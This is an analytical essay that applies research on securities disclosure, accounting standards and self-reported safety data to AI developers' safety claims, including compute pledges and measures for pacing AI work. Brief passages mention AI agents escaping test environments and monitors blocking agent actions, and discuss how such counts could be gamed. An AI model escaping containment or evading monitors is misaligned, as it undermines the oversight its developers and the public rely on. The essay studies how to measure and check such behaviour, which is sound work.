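The disclosure index averages six items, such as whether the prospectus must reveal directors' pay, who owns large stakes and the company's transactions with insiders. On pay, a country scores 1 if the company must report each director's amount, 0.5 if it must report only the total and 0 if neither is required. The liability index measures how easily investors can recover losses from a misleading prospectus. A country scores 1 if investors have to prove only that the prospectus was misleading, and 0 if they must prove intent or gross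 negligence or cannot recover at all. The public enforcement index covers the regulator's independence, its power to make rules, investigate and issue orders, and the criminal penalties for a misleading prospectus.

| Country | Disclosure | Liability | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Canada | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| France | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Netherlands | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
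| Spain | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Germany | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The researchers then compared these scores with seven measures of stock market development, allowing for national income, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' rights under company law. Countries with higher disclosure scores did better on all seven. A rise of 0.5, roughly the increase from the Dutch score to the US score, was associated with 52% more listed companies per person and an increase in the value of shares held by outside investors equal to 27% of GDP. The results for liability were nearly as strong. When the researchers tested all three indices together, disclosure was statistically significant for all seven measures, liability for three and public enforcement for none.

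La Porta and colleagues concluded that securities laws work mainly by helping investors to protect themselves, and that regulators play "a modest role at best". The World Bank gave similar advice to governments in 2006. But four years earlier, in a draft with the same title, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002) had reported that public enforcement does benefit securities markets, especially in countries with efficient government bureaucracies. In the published paper, public enforcement was still associated with larger markets among the richer half of the countries.

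### Regulators' staff and budgets

The public enforcement index measures a regulator's powers, but a regulator with wide powers may rarely use them. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, instead measured the regulator's resources, using the number of staff who oversee securities markets relative to population and the regulator's budget relative to GDP. Their main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

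The two approaches rank some countries very differently. France scores well above average for formal powers, but its regulator's budget was $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the average. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain had just over eight. Jackson and Roe also compared the 2006 index of formal powers with another that economists had built for the same purpose, and found almost no correlation between them (-0.11).

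Public enforcement mattered when measured by resources. Staffing was significantly related to the size and activity of stock markets in 19 of 20 tests, and budgets were in all of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the budget went with nearly double the stock market value relative to GDP, while the same increase in the disclosure index went with a rise of less than 20%. Disclosure rules often remained significant when tested alongside resources, but liability rules rarely did, and countries with stricter liability sometimes had smaller markets.

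La Porta and his co-authors had also tested staffing and found no effect. Their result may differ because of how they counted staff. Jackson and Roe point out that the earlier paper does not mention adjusting the number of employees for the size of the country. Without that adjustment, a regulator with 500 staff would count the same in a country of 5 million people as in one of a billion.

Jackson and Roe's result depends partly on Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Singapore, which are unusual in having both big financial markets and well-funded regulators. When the researchers used two standard methods to reduce the influence of extreme cases, regulators' resources remained significant in 71% of tests under one method and 50% under the other. Disclosure was significant in 54% and 63%, respectively. These results support the view that enforcement matters about as much as disclosure rules, but not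 that it matters more.

A budget is also an imperfect measure of enforcement. Nigeria's regulator appeared to have four times the American budget relative to GDP, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point, corruption or jobs that involved little work. The United States and Britain spent similar amounts, but American regulators imposed more penalties. Counting penalties would be imperfect too, because a regulator may impose few of them when companies are too afraid of it to break the rules.

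### Changes over time

A comparison of countries at one moment can't show whether strong regulators produce large markets or large markets pay for strong regulators. Jackson and Roe thought both happened. Researchers can learn more by following a country before and after a change.

*The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), by Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk, compares the effects of banning insider trading and of enforcing the ban. By the end of 1998, 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. The return that investors demanded for holding a country's shares fell after the first prosecution, but did not change after the ban became law. Some governments may have begun prosecuting as part of wider reforms, which may explain part of the fall.

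In the 2000s, European Union member states introduced common rules on market abuse and company reporting at different times. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz used this as a natural experiment in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2016). They found that shares became easier to trade after a country adopted the rules, and that the improvement was greater where the government implemented them strictly and already had a record of stringent regulation. Countries that started with weaker regulation did not catch up by adopting the common rules.

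Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang go further in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They argue that newer research has established that enforcement drives market outcomes, rather than the reverse. Jackson co-wrote the 2009 paper, so he is defending a position he already held. Much of the evidence they describe also concerns the SEC, and findings about such a large and experienced regulator may not apply to a new agency with few staff.

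### Why a company's country matters

Some facts about a country's companies can be easy to find while others stay hidden. In *What Determines Corporate Transparency?* (2004), Robert Bushman, Joseph Piotroski and Abbie Smith collected many national measures of what outsiders can learn about listed companies. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, they found two groups. Financial transparency covers how much companies report about their finances, how promptly they report it, and how widely analysts and the press spread it. Governance transparency covers the information outsiders need to hold directors and managers to account, such as their pay and shareholdings.

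Governance transparency depended mainly on the legal system, and was higher in countries with a common-law tradition and efficient courts. Financial transparency depended mainly on politics, and was higher where the state owned fewer companies and banks and was less likely to seize private wealth. One plausible reason is that a company that fears officials will take its profits has a motive to hide them, whatever the accounting rules require. A government that improves its courts might therefore make it easier to find out who runs a company without making the company's accounts more open.

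Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004), in *Why Do Countries Matter So Much for Corporate Governance?*, asked how much choice individual companies have over their governance and disclosure. They used the brokerage CLSA's ratings of corporate governance, mostly in developing countries, and Standard & Poor's ratings of how much companies disclosed. A company's country explained 39% of the variation in CLSA's ratings and 73% in Standard & Poor's. At 100%, all companies in the same country would have the same score.

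The researchers then added company features such as size, ownership, cash and growth opportunities. These explained about a further 8% of the variation in disclosure scores in developed countries, but almost no additional variation in developing countries.

To explain this, the researchers modelled a founder who controls a company and can divert some of its money. Diverting money becomes more costly for him as the law's protection of investors, p, and the company's own safeguards, q, increase. In a simplified version with their cost function, a founder who owns a share s of the company does best by diverting this fraction of its cash:

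f = (1 − s) / (p + q)

If the founder owns 60%, p is 1 and the company has no safeguards of its own, he diverts 40% of the cash. Of every $100 the company earns, $60 remains, and the outside investors receive their 40% share of it, or $24. If the company adds safeguards that raise q to 1, he diverts 20% and the outside investors receive $32. Investors who expect this will pay more for the shares, so the founder gains from the safeguards when he sells shares.

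But safeguards cost money, and in a poor country a company may be unable to get some of them, such as an auditor whom investors trust. If the stock market is also too small for the company to raise much money, the founder gains little from a better share price and has little reason to pay for safeguards. Doidge and colleagues therefore expect companies to adopt the fewest voluntary safeguards in countries where the law gives investors the weakest protection.

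The ratings probably exaggerate the importance of a company's country, because they also give credit for practices that the law requires. If a country makes every company publish its directors' pay, all of them earn that credit, and the country appears to explain it. Standard & Poor's scored whether annual reports contained certain items, not whether those items were true. Neither the country nor the company features the researchers tried explained most of the variation in CLSA's ratings.

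### Companies that list abroad

A company from a country with weak rules can sell its shares in New York and accept American disclosure requirements. Lawyers call this bonding, because the company gives investors a way to punish it. If bonding works, a company can escape some of the limits of its home country.

Investors seem to value such listings. In *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (2004), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that foreign companies with American listings were worth 16.5% more, relative to their assets, than other companies from the same countries at the end of 1997. The difference was 37% for those on the major exchanges. But companies choose whether to list abroad. Those with good prospects and little to hide have more reason to do so, and some of them would have been worth more even without the listing.

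The evidence from governance ratings is mixed. Among companies from less developed countries, features such as size and growth opportunities helped explain the ratings of those listed on American exchanges, but not of those traded only at home. This suggests that access to foreign money gives companies more reason to improve their governance. But in another test, which controlled for all differences between countries, company features added no more to the explanation of ratings for internationally listed firms than for other firms.

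In *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005), Jordan Siegel found that neither the SEC nor small shareholders had effectively enforced American securities law against foreign companies. Some insiders in Mexico took advantage of this and went unpunished. Other companies came through an economic downturn with a clean record and then found it easier to raise money for years afterwards, helped more by their reputation for honesty than by the threat of American law.

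### Mine-safety records in financial reports

After the 2010 explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine, Congress added a mine-safety disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act. Mine owners that file reports with the SEC must include their mines' serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, the owner must also disclose it within four business days. The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, so the rule mainly changed where investors would see them.

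*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not, before and after the rule. Both groups faced the same safety law and the same inspectors. If, for example, injuries fell by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of 12 percentage points.

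The rule reduced safety citations by an estimated 11% and injuries by an estimated 13%. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines spent more time on safety. Share prices and mutual-fund holdings suggested that investors had noticed the new reports.

Mine companies report their own injuries, but government inspectors issue the citations. The fall in citations therefore makes it less likely that companies had simply begun to hide more injuries. It is harder to rule out an effect of the explosion itself, which had happened at a mine owned by a listed company. Other listed companies might have become more careful even without the new rule.

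The result matters for checkability because the information was already public. Before 2010, an investor could have looked up every mine a company owned and added up the violations, but few investors had reason to take the time. Putting the figures in a document investors already read made checking faster.

### Self-reported toxic emissions

American factories have a longer record of publishing safety information about themselves. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants don't have to install monitors to measure their releases and may calculate estimates instead.

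James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the government first released the data. Reported emissions fell sharply over the following years, and supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as a success.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared plants' reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors to see whether the air had also become cleaner. For some chemicals, the large reductions that plants reported did not match the changes at the monitors. The comparison has limits because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and wind can carry emissions away from it.

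Their second test examined the first digits of the reported numbers rather than comparing amounts. In many sets of naturally occurring numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time, 2 about 18% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. When people make figures up, they tend to spread the first digits more evenly. If the monitor readings for a chemical followed the pattern, accurate reports should have followed it too. For lead and nitric acid, the plants' reports did not. Investigators can use such a mismatch to decide which reports to check, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied, because rough estimates and rounding can also disturb the pattern.

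Accurate reports can also mislead. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, so its releases disappear from the inventory when its use falls just below that amount. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that plants dropping below the threshold could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

Organisations can also improve a published figure by avoiding difficult cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) reported that surgeons and hospitals responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but doctors could see differences that the adjustment missed. An AI developer that chooses which tests to publish has more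 freedom to improve its figures than these surgeons had.

### Environmental and social reporting rules

Many countries now require companies to report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, which may range from carbon emissions to workplace accidents. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner, Tang and Zhong, 2024) studies the effects of these requirements using the different dates on which countries introduced them.

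One study found that companies' shares became easier to trade after reporting became compulsory. The effect was stronger when a government body, rather than a stock exchange, imposed the rule, and when companies had to comply in full. Under the weaker "comply or explain" approach, a company may leave something out if it gives a reason. The companies that investors had known least about gained the most.

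Easier trading suggests that investors had become less worried about dealing with someone who knew more than they did, but it is weak evidence that the companies had become safer. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, reported that companies were less likely to have damaging environmental or social incidents after the rules took effect, and that the quality of their reports improved. Since ESG covers so many subjects, neither result shows how well the rules work for any one kind of safety claim.

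### Doubts about the evidence

Countries with strict disclosure rules tend to differ from others in many ways. They may also have faster courts, a freer press or a longer history of share ownership, and 49 countries are too few to separate all these influences. La Porta and his co-authors tried to address this by using the origin of each country's commercial law. Britain spread common law through its empire long before modern stock markets existed, so today's markets could not have caused that spread. But the empire also spread other institutions that might help markets to grow. The researchers acknowledged that they could not be certain that securities laws caused the differences.

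Turning laws into numbers can also introduce errors. Both the 2006 and the 2009 papers control for shareholders' rights using versions of an index that La Porta and others first published in 1998. Holger Spamann rechecked the laws with local lawyers and reported in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010) that many of the original scores were wrong. The correlation between his scores and the old ones was only 0.53, and some well-known findings disappeared when he used the corrected scores. The disclosure index is a different measure, but it could also contain errors because it relied on the answers of one lawyer per country.

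Studies within one country avoid some of these problems, though they still need a good comparison group. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California, and the result became a standard argument for disclosure. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019. They found that a salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before grading began, that the end of the outbreak explained the later fall, and that the grades had no detectable effect.

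Most of the cross-country research measures transparency indirectly, through the size of the stock market, the ease of trading or the number of items in an annual report. A stock market may grow because investors can check companies better, or because taxes have fallen. Jackson and Roe found that neither disclosure rules nor regulators' resources predicted how efficient or stable a country's stock market was, although one might have expected both to do so if they gave investors better information.

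The companies in these studies are also a selected group, because nearly all chose to sell shares to the public. Some leave a market when its rules become stricter. From 1999, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an American market for small companies, had to file reports with the SEC or lose their place. According to Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005), about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing left, and most moved to a market with no such requirement. Anyone who studied only the companies that stayed would conclude that the rule had made the market more transparent, although outsiders had learned nothing new about those that left.

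### Applying the findings to AI developers

Suppose a law required every frontier AI developer to publish each quarter how many times an AI agent had escaped a test environment. Even with the power to demand developers' records, an enforcement agency with only three employees would be unlikely to find an escape that a developer had left out. The agency would also need people who could read the logs, and the number of staff per million inhabitants does not measure that skill.

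The mine-safety study supports putting the figure in a document that investors and journalists already read. Developers publish long system cards, and few readers will take the time to search several of them for one kind of failure. A single figure in a listed developer's quarterly report would be easier to compare with the previous quarter's. This approach would have less effect on a private developer, which has no such report or public share price.

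The count would resemble the toxic emissions data more than the mine citations, because the developer would produce it. Mine inspectors can enter a mine without the owner's permission, and the government can place an air monitor outside a factory fence. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check a model that a developer uses only internally. A developer could reduce its count by looking for escapes less carefully, or by defining them so narrowly that most incidents would not count. Outside auditors could help if they did not depend on the developer. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, this kind of independence made pollution audits more truthful.

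The findings about stock markets apply least to AI safety. An investor who can't check a company's claims can offer less for its shares or buy something else. People who might be harmed by an AI system can't protect themselves this way, and many of them will never have dealt with its developer. A disclosure rule could therefore give investors everything they need to price the shares without giving the public enough to judge the danger.

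It would also be hard to tell whether the rule had worked. The mine researchers could compare yearly injury counts between two large groups of mines. Only about a dozen companies have safety frameworks, and the accidents that matter most may be very rare. If a disaster would otherwise happen once every 10 years across the industry, a 13% reduction would make it once every 11.5 years, and no one could detect that difference in time to improve the rule. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as minor escapes and failed safeguards, and they do not yet know how well these predict a disaster.

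## What accounting standards do for a figure, and what safety figures lack

Outsiders can't compare companies' figures if each company counts in its own way, even when disclosure is required and the requirement is well enforced. Financial accounting addresses this with detailed standards. American companies follow US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and more than 140 countries and territories require most listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). AI developers have no equivalent standards for the safety figures they publish, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

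### What makes a revenue figure checkable

Suppose a software company reports that its revenue last year was $10 million. If that is false, an outsider with access to the books can prove it, because accounting rules and practice supply six things:

1. A definition. Revenue is income from supplying customers with goods or services. A $4 million bank loan isn't revenue, even though the cash arrives in the same account.
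2. A measurement rule. If a customer pays $12 million on 1 October for a year's subscription, the company has supplied three of the twelve months by 31 December. It records $3 million for that year, not $12 million.
3. A reporting entity, which is the company or group of companies whose affairs the report covers. Sales by another business that happens to have the same owner don't count.
4. A period, with fixed first and last days.
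5. Records. The company keeps contracts, invoices and bank statements, and its auditor must keep the working papers for seven years.
6. A rule for errors. If the company finds that it counted $2 million twice, it must restate last year's revenue as $8 million and explain why. It can't quietly take the $2 million off this year's figure.

Once a listed American company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its old accounts, it has four business days to say so. It must also recover bonuses that executives earned because of the wrong figures.

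A figure that follows all these rules can still confuse people. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss was a $72.4 billion charge, mainly because the company's rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The operating loss, from running the business, was $693 million. Readers can separate the charge from the operating loss because the standards define each line.

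### Consolidation

A corporate group could hide debts or losses in a company that it leaves out of its accounts, so consolidation rules determine when a parent company must include another entity. Under IFRS, the parent must include any entity it controls. It has control if it has power over the entity's main activities, its own returns depend on how the entity performs, and it can use that power to affect those returns. An owner with 48% of the votes may have control if thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and have never acted together. American rules start from a majority of votes but also cover entities that a company controls by other means, such as contracts.

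Enron, an American energy company, kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as independent. In November 2001, it admitted that it should have consolidated two of them, Chewco and JEDI. The correction cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $405 million and added $628 million to its debt at the end of 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

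Consolidated accounts also cancel out payments within the group. Suppose an AI developer pays $100 million to a sister company for safety tests, and the sister company spends $30 million on staff and computers and keeps the rest as profit. The developer could truthfully announce that it spent $100 million on safety, though the group as a whole spent $30 million.

The accounting boundary may be too narrow for a safety claim. If the developer owns 30% of a joint venture that it influences but does not control, its accounts show its share of the venture's profit on a single line. An accident there would not appear in an incident count that used the same boundary. BP's investors faced a similar problem with rigs owned by contractors. Companies that report carbon emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used voluntary standard, may draw the boundary by ownership share, by financial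 control or by who operates the site, but they must disclose which they chose.

### Why a common standard is not enough

*Incentives versus Standards* (Ray Ball, Ashok Robin and Joanna Shuang Wu, 2003) examines companies in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. These economies took their accounting rules largely from British, American and international standards, which had a reputation for high quality. But families controlled many listed companies. Lenders and partners could get information privately, and managers had little reason to fear shareholder lawsuits.

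The researchers tested how quickly companies admitted losses. If a factory worth $50 million is suddenly worth $10 million, its owner can record a $40 million loss at once or spread it over ten years. Using roughly 2,700 annual results from 1984 to 1996, the researchers treated a fall in the share price as a sign of bad news and checked whether profit fell in the same year. Companies in all four economies were slow to report bad news, and their reporting was no better than that of companies in countries such as Germany and Japan, whose standards then had a weaker reputation. The test is rough, because share prices may be a poor guide to news in small markets, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that good rules alone produce good accounts.

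A larger test came when many countries made IFRS compulsory, most of them in 2005. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi, 2008) covers more than 3,100 companies that had to switch, across 26 countries. On average, their shares became 3% to 6% easier to trade, compared with the typical level before the change. The gains appeared only in countries where legal enforcement was strong and companies had reasons to be open. Companies that had already switched by choice gained the most, even though the new requirement changed little for them. The researchers therefore doubted that the standards were the main cause.

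Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) looked for another cause in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, which covers 35 countries. When the European rules took effect, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom also began to review companies' accounts more actively. Trading improved in these five countries but little, if at all, in the others that adopted IFRS, even those with strong legal systems. Among companies that faced the new reviews, those that did not switch to IFRS gained about as much as those that did.

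In a published commentary, Mary Barth and Doron Israeli argued that the result also fits a different view, in which standards and enforcement help most when they arrive together. The five countries may also have made other changes at the same time. Even if enforcement improves on average, it can still fail in individual cases. Germany's new review panel failed to uncover the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. According to press reports, the panel had assigned one employee to the case.

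### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team's research on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, just after Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune* that, according to about half a dozen unnamed people, the team never received close to 20% and OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

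OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much it had promised. Even with that number, their answer would have depended on how they interpreted the promise.

Suppose a hypothetical developer makes the same pledge on a day when it has 20,000 chips running and contracts for 30,000 more. It keeps signing contracts, and over the next 12 months it uses an average of 80,000 chips. Its alignment team uses the equivalent of 1,000 chips running all year. Tests for dangerous abilities use another 1,500. Training products to refuse harmful requests uses another 3,500, although some of that training also makes the products more useful.

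| What counts as safety work | Share of the 20,000 chips running on the day | Share of the 50,000 chips running or ordered | Share of the 80,000 chips used during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment team only (1,000 chips) | 5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| Team and dangerous-ability tests (2,500 chips) | 12.5% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Team, tests and refusal training (6,000 chips) | 30% | 12% | 7.5% |

The developer used the same chips in every cell of the table, but the share ranges from 1.25% to 30%. The words "secured to date" rule out the last column, because it includes many chips that the developer ordered after the pledge. People who shorten the pledge to "20% of its computing power" are still using that column.

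The period matters as much as the denominator. If the developer promised 20% in each of the four years, only the 30% result is enough. If it promised a total equal to 20% of one year's computing, spread evenly over four years, 5% a year is enough and only one of the six results in the first two columns falls short. If it may provide most of the computing in the fourth year, it could give the team none in the first year without breaking the promise. Kahn's sources described the same uncertainty inside OpenAI about how to spread the 20%.

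The pledge also becomes less demanding as the developer grows, because it fixes an amount based on the developer's chips on one day. A pledge of one-fifth of 50,000 chips commits 10,000. If the developer has 400,000 chips in the fourth year, it can keep the promise with 2.5% of them.

The press reports are good evidence that OpenAI's team received much less than it had been led to expect. They don't settle whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because the wording allowed a late start and the company said that other groups would continue the work. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first of the four years, so it is hard to believe that the company was saving the computing power for later. A checkable pledge would have named a quantity. For example, OpenAI could have promised that the alignment team would use at least 20 million hours on a given type of chip by June 2024, and that the company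 would publish the total every quarter.

### Anthropic's 6% figure

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure with a clearer denominator and period. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computing power as one of three measures the company wants the public to have. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluation tests and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) as examples of safety work.

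When computing power advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and called its results conservative for that reason, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

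A company's workload changes, so a figure for one week may not be typical. Suppose safety research uses 600 units of computing a week and all research uses 10,000, so safety's share is 6%. If the safety researchers do the same work but a large training run doubles the total to 20,000, the share falls to 3%. In a quiet week of 5,000 units, it rises to 12%. Accounting standards limit this problem by requiring results for the whole year, including the bad weeks.

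News outlets soon disagreed about what Anthropic had measured. Soni, Infobae and Business Today describe the 12% as safety's share of the research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, which has nothing to do with safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which changes both the denominator and the kind of work. Journalists also make mistakes about profits, but they can look up what "operating profit" means, and other companies that report it mean much the same thing.

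Anthropic's 6% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, because OpenAI's percentage referred to all the computing power it had secured by a certain date, for any purpose, while Anthropic's leaves out the computing power that serves customers.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale doesn't appear to fill the gap. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes the confidential draft that Reuters had seen in September. It reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no amount. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Its cover carries the usual warning that no regulator has judged whether the contents are accurate.

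The public filing shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That total includes the cost of running Claude for customers, so an investor can't take 6% of it to estimate spending on safety. If the July week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of computing if half the total went to research, or about $135 million if a quarter did. Neither estimate includes the salaries of safety researchers.

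### How far financial standards reach

American rules require a company to treat most research and development as an expense in the year it happens and to disclose the total, but they don't require it to divide that total by purpose. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, a new rule will make listed companies break down their main expense lines into items such as employee pay and depreciation. Investors will be able to see how much of the research expense was employee pay, but not how much of that pay was for safety work.

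Another route is segment reporting, which requires a company to publish separate results for its main lines of business, as its chief executive or a similar decision-maker sees them. Since 2024, the company must also disclose the significant expenses within each segment that are regularly reported to that person. A safety department that earns no revenue is unlikely to be a segment. In principle, an AI developer could still have to publish its safety costs under this rule, but only if they were large enough and its chief executive regularly received them as part of a segment's results.

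The rules on loss contingencies cover possible losses from something that has already happened. Suppose an AI agent has damaged a hospital's records and the hospital has sued for $60 million. Under US GAAP, if the developer will probably lose and can estimate the amount, it must record the loss now. If a loss is reasonably possible but not probable, it must describe the case in the notes to its financial statements. If the chance is remote, it generally does not have to disclose the case. Because the rules do not cover disasters that have not happened, a developer that privately put the risk of one at 1% a year would record nothing for it, however large the damage might be. It might still have to discuss the danger in the risk factors section of a prospectus.

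A listed company can also publish figures that the standards don't define, such as the number of people who use its app each month. In 2020, the SEC issued guidance on using such figures in the part of a report where management discusses the company's results. Under this guidance, the company should define the figure clearly, explain how it calculates the figure and why it is useful to investors, and disclose any change of method. If Anthropic put its safety share into its quarterly reports, the guidance would apply, and a change in what counted as safety work would be easier to notice. Anthropic could still choose the original definition.

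### Injury rates and sustainability standards

Some safety figures already have rules as exact as those for revenue. American employers calculate their injury rate as the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is equivalent to 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A factory with 6 recordable injuries in 300,000 hours has a rate of 4. An injury is recordable if, for example, it requires medical treatment beyond first aid, and federal rules list which treatments count as first aid. It was possible to show that Massey had misreported its accidents because a mine's accident rate had a definition and there were records to check it against.

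An AI developer could report a similar rate, and Anthropic has published something close to one. It reported that its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August 2026, or roughly 21,000 actions. But like a count of escaped agents, this rate could fall because the company looks less carefully. What counts as a blocked action depends on how the company sets its monitor, whereas an injury happens whether or not anyone is watching for it.

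Sustainability reporting is the broadest attempt to bring accounting methods to non-financial claims. Without common definitions, companies and raters reach very different results. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compares six agencies' ESG ratings of companies and finds an average correlation of 0.54. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same quality differently. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits from employees. Only 6% arose because they weighted the qualities differently.

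The International Sustainability Standards Board, which belongs to the same foundation as the IFRS accounting board, issued its first two standards in 2023, a general one (IFRS S1) and one on climate. IFRS S1 includes many of the requirements that make revenue checkable. A company's disclosures must cover the same entity and period as its financial accounts, and the company must correct material errors in earlier figures. By mid-2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted the standards, used them in some form or were completing plans to do so. Neither standard defines a measure of safety research at an AI developer.

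The US federal government has moved the other way. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. California requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, and its regulator set the first deadline for August 2026. A large AI developer may therefore have to use a recognised standard to report its data centres' emissions, but can choose its own method for reporting what its AI systems do.

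The European Union's standards are closer to what the public would need. A company must report matters that affect its finances and also its significant effects on people and the environment, including the personal safety of its customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about risks to anyone other than investors and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The European standards partly meet that need, but a deal reached in December 2025 limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue, which is fewer companies than lawmakers first planned. The deal also dropped a plan to move from limited assurance, in which the auditor reports only that nothing seemed wrong, to the fuller checks used for financial accounts.

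The international board that sets auditing standards published a common standard for this work, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Before accepting a job, the auditor must establish that the company's criteria for its figures are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that readers will have access to those criteria. If a company provided a safety share without defining safety work, the auditor would have to ask for a definition or turn the job down.

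### A draft standard for computing power

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose rules that would supply most of these missing pieces and let outsiders verify that a developer has slowed its work on more capable models. The developer would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the time and the person or agent responsible. It would convert its use of different chips into one unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each report would include an estimated error rate, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects picked at random from those the developer had classed as not advancing capabilities.

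Their example report shows why the categories need to be public. In it, a hypothetical developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for other research, and 4% to run classifiers that check for misuse. The other research is about 6% of all research computing, but if the developer also counts the classifiers as safety work, it can claim 8% of its total computing.

The hardest part is deciding which research advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than the rule Anthropic described, which counts work as capabilities research when it serves both purposes equally, and so seems to let projects that mainly serve safety count as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to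 count too much work as capabilities rather than too little. They want a definition that experts would mostly agree on and that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to get around it. They point out that the simplest robust definition would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but a limit based on that definition would restrict safety research too.

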